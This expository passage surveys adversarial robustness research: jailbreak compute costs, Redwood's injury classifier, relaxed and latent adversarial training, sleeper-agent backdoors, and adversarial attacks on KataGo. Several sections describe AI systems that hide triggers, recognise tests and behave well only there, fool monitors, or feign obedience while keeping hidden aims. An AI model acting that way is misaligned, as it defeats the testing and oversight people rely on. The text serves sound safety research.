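| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
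| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

Tulu 3 was hardest to break after the first stage of instruction training and became easier to break in later stages, so the version a developer releases may not be its most robust. The larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort to break as the smallest with gradient-guided search, but less than three times as much with templates, so an attacker will choose templates. Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with the two low-effort methods but easier to break with gradient-guided search, which succeeded on 67% of requests after ten steps, up from 36%.

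These compute figures are useful for comparing models, but all of them are low. Even 500 trillion operations take a data-centre processor only a few seconds at full speed. The figures are also upper bounds, because someone may find an attack that needs less compute. An attacker can sometimes reduce the compute needed by preparing an attack on a small open model and using it on a larger one. This worked on 15% of requests in a test against the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

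For a commercial model, the number of requests is an easier measure of the same thing. Anthropic counted how many requests Anvil needed before half its sessions had extracted a substantial part of a model's hidden reasoning. Successive improvements to the classifiers raised the number from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. Over the same period, the share of recorded attacks that the classifiers missed fell by a factor of nearly 80, from 31.5% to 0.4%, but an attacker that could adapt needed only about three times as many requests. In real use, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1 and from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5, though Anthropic had also made other changes and does not credit Anvil with all the improvement.

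## Training against rare and catastrophic failures

When one attack in a thousand succeeds against a chatbot, its developer can usually repair the damage and retrain the chatbot. Some safety researchers want a higher standard for future systems, because a single failure of a powerful enough system could cause irreversible harm. Paul Christiano argued in 2018 that such a system would have to perform well on average in training and also avoid failing very badly on inputs that were unlike those in training or too rare to have appeared there. He thought the difficulty of doing this was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might prove impossible.

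Christiano was mainly concerned with what he called malign failures, in which a system remains competent but uses its abilities to do something harmful. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it cannot handle and performs badly. An agent that runs a company's servers fails benignly if an unfamiliar error makes it crash, and malignly if it skilfully disables the company's monitoring. The line between the two is not always clear. If a system predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction, a small error in the prediction leads it to pursue the wrong goal skilfully. Christiano was more hopeful about preventing malign failures than about preventing every mistake.

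### What a clean record proves

A developer might try to rule out rare failures by running a great many tests. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the problem at OpenAI, calculated how much such tests can prove in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Suppose a model behaves acceptably at each step with an unknown probability p, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After M steps without a failure, the probability density of p is (M + 1)p^M, which is concentrated near 1. The chance that the next N steps also go well is the average of p^N under this density:

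∫ (M + 1) p^M p^N dp, from 0 to 1 = (M + 1)/(M + N + 1)

After M clean test steps, the chance of at least one failure in the next N steps is therefore N/(M + N + 1). After a million clean steps, that chance is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and 50% over the next million. To keep it at 1%, a developer needs about 99 clean test steps for every step of use, or 99 billion for a system that will handle a billion requests.

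Hubinger calls the starting assumption conservative because it treats a model that fails half the time as no less likely than one that almost never fails. A developer who starts from a more favourable assumption will get a lower figure, but the extra confidence comes from the assumption, not the tests.

The figure also falls sharply if people can recover from one failure and only a second would do lasting harm. The 1% chance over 10,000 steps then becomes about 0.01%, or about two in 100 million if the two failures must happen on consecutive steps. Backups and the ability to shut a system down may therefore reduce the risk more cheaply than further testing.

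These figures all assume that tests and real use present the same mix of situations. If they do, even a model trying to evade the tests gains little. Suppose it benefits from misbehaving at least once in use, but only if it never misbehaved in testing. With a million test steps and 10,000 steps of use, its best plan is to misbehave at random about once in a million steps. Testing would then catch it 63% of the time, and if it got through, its chance of misbehaving in use would again be about 1%. A model that can tell tests from real use can do far better by behaving perfectly in every test.

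*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that gets more information from a small test than counting failures alone. It measures how likely each query is to elicit the bad behaviour, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolates from the ten worst queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 10,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million queries will succeed with probability 10⁻², so a developer can expect failures without having seen any in the test. The forecast depends on the test containing enough extreme queries to show the pattern, and it cannot anticipate a trigger if those queries include no similar but weaker triggers.

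### Searching for failures and proving their absence

An adversary should need fewer tests than random sampling because it looks for failures deliberately. But Christiano worried that each new failure may be much harder to find than the last. He imagined an adversary that needs 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. It finds the tenth in 17 minutes, but the 25th takes more than a year and the 35th more than a thousand years. Since the world is much more complex than any training procedure, the system will eventually fail in ways that the adversary had no time to find.

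A proof would cover every input, as certified robustness does for small changes to an image. But a proof needs an exact definition of catastrophic behaviour, and nobody knows how to write one. Christiano suggested training a model to predict the overseer's verdicts and using that model as the definition. The model could be very slow, because the developer would need it only during training, and the proof would ensure that a faster system was equally reliable.

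Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted that this would be practical. He expected a worst-case proof to require checking the definition orders of magnitude more often than training uses its data, and he expected the ratio to worsen in more complex environments. Christiano replied that the amount of computation might depend on the property. He said some properties are easy to satisfy, for instance because any given model has a close neighbour with the property. If the task itself is hard to learn, proving such a property may add little to the computation needed for training. Shah was also sceptical about adversaries. He thought an adversary with enough information about a model might well find every serious failure, but that it would be very hard for anyone to *know* that it had.

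### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In 2022 a team at Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab, tested how close adversarial training could come to eliminating a failure. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues gave a system three sentences of a story and required it to add one more that introduced no new physical injury to any character. Daniel Ziegler explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), that injury stood in for some catastrophic act by a future AI system.

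A language model trained on fan fiction proposed the sentences, and a classifier with 304 million parameters screened them. If the classifier rejected a sentence, the language model proposed another. Redwood trained only the classifier. It started with about 166,000 passages that paid contractors had labelled, roughly 10% of which contained an injury, and then added examples from three kinds of attack:

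- **Unaided people.** Contractors wrote passages that contained an injury but that the classifier rated less than 5% likely to contain one. This produced 1,492 training examples.
- **Automatic paraphrases.** The language model GPT-3 reworded these passages, and Redwood kept the versions that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
- **People with a rewriting tool.** The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, it listed plausible replacements, with those that lowered the score most at the top. This added 4,904 examples.

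Ziegler and colleagues then measured how long contractors needed to fool the classifier. The table gives averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per failure found, with the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Minutes per failure found, without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in randomly drawn passages | 2 | 2 |

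Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding a failure but had no measurable effect on the failure rate on random passages. However, only two failures turned up among about 100,000 random passages, so the test was too small to detect even a fairly large improvement. Searching for failures deliberately also took far less work than random sampling, which required labelling about 50,000 passages per failure, while a contractor with the tool could find one in less than half an hour.

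Much of the system's reliability came from a very strict threshold. The final classifiers rejected any sentence they rated more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, which meant rejecting around a quarter of harmless passages. This did little harm here, because the language model could generate another sentence and raters liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. On a task with only a few acceptable answers, such a threshold might reject all of them.

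Redwood later said that the tone of its first announcement had been too positive and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. It had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. After publication, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and got the classifier to accept a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, with the chance of an injury rated at 0.10%. The team also found that the classifier had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it classified more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, though people had labelled most of them injurious.

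The team blamed several of its own choices. It had asked contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases, such as a hint that someone had died the day before, and the classifier never trained on blatant ones. Redwood also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse the same few tricks. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising the style of these attacks and flagging it more readily.

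Redwood did not think the result proved that the approach cannot work, and the mistakes it lists support that view. But the result was still far from the target. If each further round of improvement doubled the time needed to find a failure, it would take about twelve more rounds for that time to reach one person's full working year, and the first doubling was probably the easiest.

Most of the classifier's failures were also benign in Christiano's sense. In one passage, someone points at a character's hand and says "It's your only one!" The classifier missed the injury, probably because it did not understand what had happened to the other hand. A larger model would make fewer such errors without being better aligned. Redwood proposed that future experiments count only vividly described injuries and train the story-writing model itself. A model that knows nothing about injuries would then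 almost never fail, and any model that did fail would be capable of avoiding the failure.

### Triggers that are easier to recognise than to produce

Redwood's contractors could write any passage they could think of, but some failures occur only on inputs that an adversary can't produce. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number was published as a challenge to codebreakers, and nobody had factored it when he proposed the example. The model can check for the factors with one multiplication, but even an adversary who understood the model perfectly could be unable to find them. Adversarial training would then have no failures to train on, and the model would fail when somebody published the factors.

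No one expects a model to learn this exact rule, but other triggers have the same structure. Redwood's researchers gave the example of a valid Bitcoin transaction record long enough to imply that the year is 2030, which nobody can forge in advance. Hubinger described triggers for which an adversary cannot even show that a suitable input exists. His 2019 example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody knew then whether one existed.

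Christiano proposed making the adversary's job easier, an approach called relaxed adversarial training. The adversary may supply a pseudo-input instead of a concrete input. A pseudo-input describes a situation, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer judges whether the model would behave unacceptably in that situation, and training penalises the model if so. Christiano set two conditions for the allowed descriptions. If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, it must be easy to find one, and it must still be fairly easy for a good model to behave acceptably on all of them. The second condition rules out a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because any model fails on it by definition.

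"Unacceptable" is meant narrowly here, so honest mistakes and failing to do anything useful are both acceptable. Christiano wanted a standard that, combined with good average performance, would be enough to prevent disaster without making the original task much harder to learn.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* turns the proposal into a number that training can reduce. If α is the adversary's description, the penalty is

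P(an input in use fits α) × P(the model behaves unacceptably, given that the input fits α)

and the adversary picks the α that makes this product largest. Suppose one input in a million will contain the factors of RSA-2048, and the model would misbehave on 90% of those. The penalty is then 0.9 in a million. The description "an input in French" might fit 10% of inputs but lead to misbehaviour on only one in a billion of them, which gives a penalty of one in ten billion, so the adversary would choose the factors. Weighting by probability also makes it less important to ban unfair descriptions, because the overseer can judge that they hardly ever apply.

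The product is the probability that an input both fits the description and causes a failure. It therefore never exceeds the model's total failure rate, and it equals that rate only if the description covers every input on which the model would fail. A model with two unrelated triggers would receive a penalty only for the worse one. Once training had removed that trigger, the adversary could target the other.

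Someone has to estimate these probabilities without running the model on the input. Hubinger assigns this to an "amplified" overseer, for instance a person who can consult copies of the model being trained. Together, they should have all the information the model has, including which conditions it checks for. But if the model is already untrustworthy, the copies may be too, so Hubinger proposes keeping earlier versions that the developer trusts and using them to oversee later ones. If a problem appears, the overseer searches the saved versions to find where it began, and training restarts from just before that point.

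The overseer starts out uncertain, so it assigns some chance of failure to any part of a model it doesn't understand. This protects against a model that hides its trigger, but also penalises good models that nobody can understand. The proposal therefore requires a model that performs competitively and is transparent enough for the overseer to confirm it is safe. Hubinger considered this the most demanding requirement, and concluded that the approach had little chance of working without such transparency.

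Hubinger suggested dividing a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, so that the overseer could check the objective separately. Shah welcomed more work on transparency and adversarial training but was sceptical of this plan, because he expected that intelligent systems could work in many ways that don't divide into these parts. Another reader raised the more basic objection that penalising whatever looks unacceptable to the overseer may produce a model that merely looks acceptable, which would make bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He replied that the penalty has to work only before a model starts trying to fool the overseer, when the danger is ordinary overfitting, so his answer depends on the overseer noticing the problem early.

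### Changing activations in place of inputs

Readers of the RSA-2048 example suggested letting the adversary alter the model's internals. If a model contains a circuit that checks for the factors, the adversary could switch on whatever the circuit controls without finding the factors. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations, does something similar. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) point out in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that some internal states cannot arise from any real input. An adversary that perturbs activations can therefore explore situations that no adversary could write as an input, which makes the method a relaxation in Christiano's sense.

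Training against altered activations implements only part of the idea. An overseer can read a pseudo-input's description and assign it a probability, but can't do this for an altered activation, which is only a list of numbers. The penalty therefore can't be weighted by how often the situation will arise. The search also stays within a fixed distance of normal activations, and a circuit could be built so that a small change never switches it on. One reader noted that a trigger can be obscured arbitrarily well, and that no efficient general method can tell whether two circuits compute the same thing.

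Casper and colleagues tested the method on trojans, also called backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They planted eight in an image classifier and then trained it further on clean data, without showing it the triggers. They scored each method by the area under a curve that plots ordinary accuracy against resistance to the trojans. When the trigger was a patch pasted onto the image, altering activations improved this score 68% more than altering the input. When the trigger was a natural feature of the image, the advantage was only 1.5%. Natural features are probably closer to the conditions a model would learn without deliberate tampering, so the 1.5% figure is more relevant to alignment.

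They also trained a text classifier on Redwood's injury data and planted eight trojans in it by adding eight mislabelled passages to the training set, each repeated 250 times. Altering deeper activations improved the scores for trojan removal and for resistance to Redwood's human-written attacks by only about 1% compared with altering the word embeddings. With a language model that generates text, some settings of both methods made the model more susceptible to its trojans.

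Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a more specific goal. Casper's adversary pushed the model away from good answers in any direction, while theirs pushed it towards a particular kind of bad answer. They report that this made the method much better at removing backdoors from language models when the triggers were unknown. Developers still need at least a vague idea of the bad behaviour to give the adversary a target. Assuming they have one is reasonable for insults or insecure code, but less so for a form of sabotage that nobody has thought of.

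### When a model has a hidden condition

Researchers plant triggers in models so that they know what causes a failure and can check whether training has removed it. In the best-known experiment, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), Hubinger and colleagues made a language model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training could strengthen this backdoor instead of removing it. This is probably because the adversary finds prompts that only resemble the trigger, and training on them teaches the model to distinguish them from the real trigger more precisely. The developer then sees the attacks stop working, just as they would if training had removed the backdoor.

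There are too many possible triggers to search through directly. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), each trigger is a sequence of three random words. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are a trillion such sequences, and a program that tried 1,000 a second would need more than 30 years to try them all. The study tests whether a developer could remove an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. It plants eight backdoors in a model, including one that switches the output to French, one to German and one to capitals. It then removes one backdoor at a time and measures how often the others still work. If related backdoors share some of the model's internal mechanisms, removing one should weaken the others, but a backdoor with nothing in common with the known one would probably still work.

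*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) proposes editing a model's weights instead of searching for attacks. A trigger shifts the model's average activations in a consistent direction, and the method makes the weights orthogonal to that direction so that the model can't write anything along it. The tests use two language models of about 4 billion parameters and two kinds of trigger, one of them modelled on "Sleeper Agents". They also check that the edit leaves the model's general abilities and safety intact. One of the methods used for comparison trains on ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted in each, so a developer can use it only after finding the trigger.

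A planted backdoor may be a poor model of misbehaviour whose trigger arises without anyone planting it. Researchers usually plant a backdoor by training on a few thousand examples that pair a fixed trigger with a fixed response, which may leave an unusually simple trace in the network. A model that had learned to misbehave whenever nobody was checking could rely on many weak clues instead of a special phrase, and it might misbehave differently each time.

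The most plausible natural condition is whether the model is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites 2025 work in which frontier models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of ordinary use, and later reports of the same ability in open and commercial models. In one case, a frontier model's outputs stated so often that it was being tested that an outside evaluator considered its own results unreliable and declined to judge the model's alignment.

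If a model misbehaves on one request in 1,000 in ordinary use, but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in all of those, its failure rate in tests will be one in 20,000, a twentieth of the true figure. More tests of the same kind will not correct the error, because Hubinger's formula applies only when the model cannot tell tests from ordinary use.

The same problem affects training against scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A model that deceives its testers less often after such training may have become more honest, or it may have become better at recognising tests. To find out which, a developer can make the tests more realistic or interfere with the model's ability to recognise them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an experiment of the second kind, in which researchers altered a model's activations and its behaviour moved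 closer to its behaviour in ordinary use. This is useful evidence if the alteration changed the model's behaviour by removing its awareness of the test.

### Looking inside the model

If behaviour in tests is an unreliable guide, a developer can try to read the model's reasons from its internal workings. Christiano illustrated this with a story in which aliens breed humans to do mathematics and remove any who refuse. Judging by behaviour, the aliens conclude that humans always solve the problems they receive. If they could read human minds, they might discover that people cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a chance to escape.

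Christiano thought that malign failures, in particular, would be visible because they take skill, and gradient descent gives a model skills only by exercising them in training. The machinery behind a malign failure must therefore run during training, even though it produces good behaviour there. An overseer could look for it on ordinary training data without having to guess what would trigger the failure. Shah at first took this to assume that models behave unintelligently outside their training data. Christiano clarified that he assumed only that any intelligent part of a model must do *something* in training. Shah still thought that transparency could add safety but not guarantee it, since nobody can be sure that the tools show every possible failure in a form people understand.

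Christiano warned about training a model on the failures that transparency tools reveal. These tools miss some failures, and each round of training removes the ones they reveal, so after many rounds the remaining failures may be exactly those that nobody can understand. He recommended that a developer without great confidence in its tools treat a potentially catastrophic finding as a near miss and seriously rework the project, instead of training the finding away and continuing. Later experiments give the warning some support, since models trained against a monitor have sometimes kept misbehaving in ways that the monitor did not detect.

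The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, is working on a version of the idea that is meant to withstand such training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes the plan. ARC wants to estimate a model's chance of catastrophic failure from the model's weights and a description of the inputs it will receive, without needing any examples of failure. Training would then reduce this estimate, much as relaxed adversarial training reduces its penalty.

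A toy case shows how an estimate of this kind can beat sampling. Suppose a model fails exactly when 30 independent yes-or-no features of its input are all "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. The failure rate is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but someone who knew this structure could calculate the rate by multiplying 30 halves together. Real networks are much more complicated, but ARC has a method for simple networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. It works out the distribution of activations one layer at a time and estimates the network's average output more efficiently than sampling does.

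The guiding rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, either in the whole model or in any part of it. ARC makes an exception for the outside world. For example, it is willing to estimate from samples how often people ask for homework help, because training has optimised the model, but not those people, to look safe to an overseer.

Trained networks are harder to estimate than random ones because training builds structure into them, and an estimator that ignores this structure will be wrong. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that inspecting its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would. If a trigger were hidden in a model's weights this way, nobody could find it by examining the finished model. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. The researcher admits that ARC does not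 yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure to improve an estimate, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

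## Training agents by having them compete

Games are a good place to study whether training against an opponent removes rare failures. The rules determine who won, so there is no judge to fool, and a program can play millions of games without any human data. Agents usually train by self-play, meaning they play mainly against versions of themselves. Self-play has produced Go programs far stronger than any person. Researchers have since beaten the best of these programs with strategies that would lose to an amateur.

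### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. Training starts with random parameters and repeats four steps:

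1. Play a game with the current network on both sides. Before each move, a tree search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that look good to the network and moves it has seldom tried. The share of the search that each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from these.
2. Score the finished game by the rules, with z = 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
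3. Update the network so that v moves closer to z and p moves closer to π.
4. Use the updated network for both players in the next games.

The loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves and the last term keeps the parameters θ small. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each and predicts v = 0.2. The search spends 80% of its effort on the first move, and the player goes on to win. The value error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the move error is −(0.8 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.5) = 0.69. Raising the first move's probability to 0.8 lowers the move error to 0.50, the least it can be.

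The network improves because the search looks ahead, so the search's move probabilities, π, are usually a better guide than the network's own, p. Once the network has learned to imitate the search, the next search starts from better guesses and can find even better moves.

The opponent also improves at the same rate. This matters because a beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game and can't tell good ideas from bad ones by the results. In information-theoretic terms, the result of an even game carries one bit, while the result of a game with a 1% chance of an upset carries 0.08 bits on average. An agent that plays itself always gets even games, and winning them takes more skill as it improves. Researchers call this self-generated sequence of tasks an autocurriculum.

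AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The training method carries over between games better than the trained network does. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

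### Going in circles

AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, replaced its best player only when a new version won more than 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always uses its latest network. Neither rule guarantees progress, as rock, paper, scissors shows. Suppose the first champion always plays rock. Training against it produces a second champion that always plays paper, and training against that one produces a third that always plays scissors. The third beats the second but loses to the first, and the fourth plays rock again. Each new champion wins all its games against its predecessor, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's test, but the players never get better.

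One remedy is to keep all the past champions and train each new one against the whole pool. Starting again from rock, and switching whenever two replies are equally good, the first ten champions play rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock and paper. The pool then contains four rocks, three papers and three scissors. An opponent who knows this does best by playing paper, but gains an average of only 0.1 points a round against a random member of the pool, compared with 1 point against a single champion whose move it knows. As the pool grows, the shares of the three moves approach one third each, which is the equilibrium. The latest champion is still completely predictable, so to get the benefit a developer has to deploy the mixture or train one network to imitate it.

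A pool of past versions contains only strategies that the agent has already used. A league adds agents that train solely to find weaknesses in the main agent. DeepMind used a league to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II. Another method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), calculates a good mixture of the existing agents, trains a new agent to beat that mixture, and adds the new agent to the population. OpenAI trained its red-teaming model GPT-Red against many defenders at once because, in early runs, attacks learned against one defender did not always work on others.

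*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested how well such methods work by freezing each trained agent and training a new opponent to exploit it. Almost all the agents from leagues, PSRO and similar methods were harder to exploit than an agent that had trained without an opponent. That is a fairly weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much a league adds to ordinary self-play.

### Opponents that win by playing badly

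Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that had trained against random earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. The normal blocker won 47% of the time. The researchers kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it for less than 3% as long as the runner had trained. The new blocker never stood up, but it won 86% of the time. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner then fell over without being touched.

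They then hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner beat the new blocker 99% of the time but did worse than before against the normal one. The new blocker had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games, so strange behavior alone does not explain the new blocker's success.

Training the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A second attack then produced another blocker, which tripped the runner by lying down and won at least as often as the first. A runner trained only against the strange blocker also lost its ability to play against the normal one.

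These robots played worse than people would, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its parameters. It trained only on games against a frozen KataGo, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

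The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick with a fixed rule and repeated the attack. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

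This "cyclic" attack won 97.3% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step in exploring the tree of possible moves. At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games.

Amateurs can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This is a cycle like rock, paper, scissors, even though some researchers had argued that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve.

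People can also carry out the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other strong programs.

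### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped beating KataGo when KataGo used even a little search. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the repaired network at 4,096 visits of search.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo and the adversary for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The other used a new Go program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small patches. The table combines their results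 with one from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their employer, FAR.AI.

| Defence | Adversary | Defender's visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions in training, December 2023 network | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions in training, May 2024 network | Another cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
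| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it to recapture. The other attacks in the table are all versions of the cyclic attack. They differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it, but these differences don't make them harder for people to handle. KataGo apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea, even though people can easily explain the defence to a novice.

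The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to attack. At 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary's win rate plateaued at 4%, whereas the original adversary had beaten the original KataGo almost every time. However, the new adversary needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation to win most games at 512 visits. Each attack in the nine rounds also took about 18 times as much computation as the defence, so running many more rounds would take a lot of computation.

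Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. An agent that meets only opponents that evaluate positions as it does may learn a method of evaluation that works in all its own games but fails badly elsewhere. They suggest training against a much wider range of attacks, or using methods such as PSRO that might discover cyclic attacks on their own.

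*ResTNet* (2024) mixes the two kinds of network and reports that this greatly reduced a cyclic adversary's success rate, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe the design as more robust but still vulnerable. KataGo has since moved to transformers, and *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger play and fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Stronger play is weak evidence of robustness, because KataGo was already far stronger than people when it lost to the first adversaries.

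The problem also occurs outside Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies what happens when an adversary removes some of the legal moves available to agents trained by self-play on poker and other small games. Removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a related game with 5,531 states. The agents did not recover with further training.

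### Strategies nobody planned

Competition can also produce skills that the designers did not specify. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. At each moment, hiders earned 1 point if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Agents received no reward for touching objects.

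| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Early training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders first lock the ramps far from the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the shelter |
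| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

The researchers expected the fourth stage to be the last. Surfing was possible because the simulation let agents move themselves even when off the ground, so an agent that stood on a box and held it carried the box along. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* acknowledges that the team did not know its simulation allowed some of these strategies. Packt Hub lists other exploits that the team reported. Hiders pushed ramps out of the play area by exploiting the contact physics, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

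The score was a poor measure of the agents' progress. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to stop the seekers from surfing on boxes, probably because small teams often had no time to lock every box. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far objects moved and how many the agents locked. They tested the agents on five other tasks in the same simulated world, such as counting boxes and building a shelter around a given object. Agents that had trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than untrained agents on three of the tasks, so most of their skill seems to have been tied to the game.

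### Aims that nobody chose

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, argues in *Multi-agent safety* that competition in a rich simulated world could lead to artificial general intelligence, much as it helped shape human intelligence. Agents rewarded only for gathering virtual food might learn to form coalitions or work out the physics of their world. They might also acquire lasting motives, such as a drive to amass resources, because these help in almost every situation.

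Ngo doubts that a short period of later training would remove such a motive. If a developer retrained one of these agents to run a company without hoarding resources, the agent might lose the motive, or it might conclude that obeying for now would bring it more resources later. It would look like a good chief executive in both cases. Ngo considers the second outcome more likely because it takes only one extra inference, while losing the motive means undoing something that training has reinforced for a long time.

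Ngo suggests including human instructions in the simulated world from early on, rewarding obedience heavily, and choosing instructions that conflict with the agents' other motives. One reader objected that agents could learn to obey only because obedience helps them survive. Ngo shared the concern but hoped that starting early would make a large difference. Another reader pointed out that an agent could gain by imitating the human voice and demanding food, so the others would learn to distrust any instruction that was not in exactly the expected form. Ngo's introduction to the series, *Shaping safer goals*, calls its proposals "speculative brainstorming".

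In *Eight claims about multi-agent AGI safety*, Ngo sets out the claim that competing with one another made humans deceptive and hungry for power, and that competition could do the same to AI systems. A reader replied that honesty arose in the same way. Another answered that honesty evolved in groups that could penalize lying, and that this pressure may be missing between AI systems and people.

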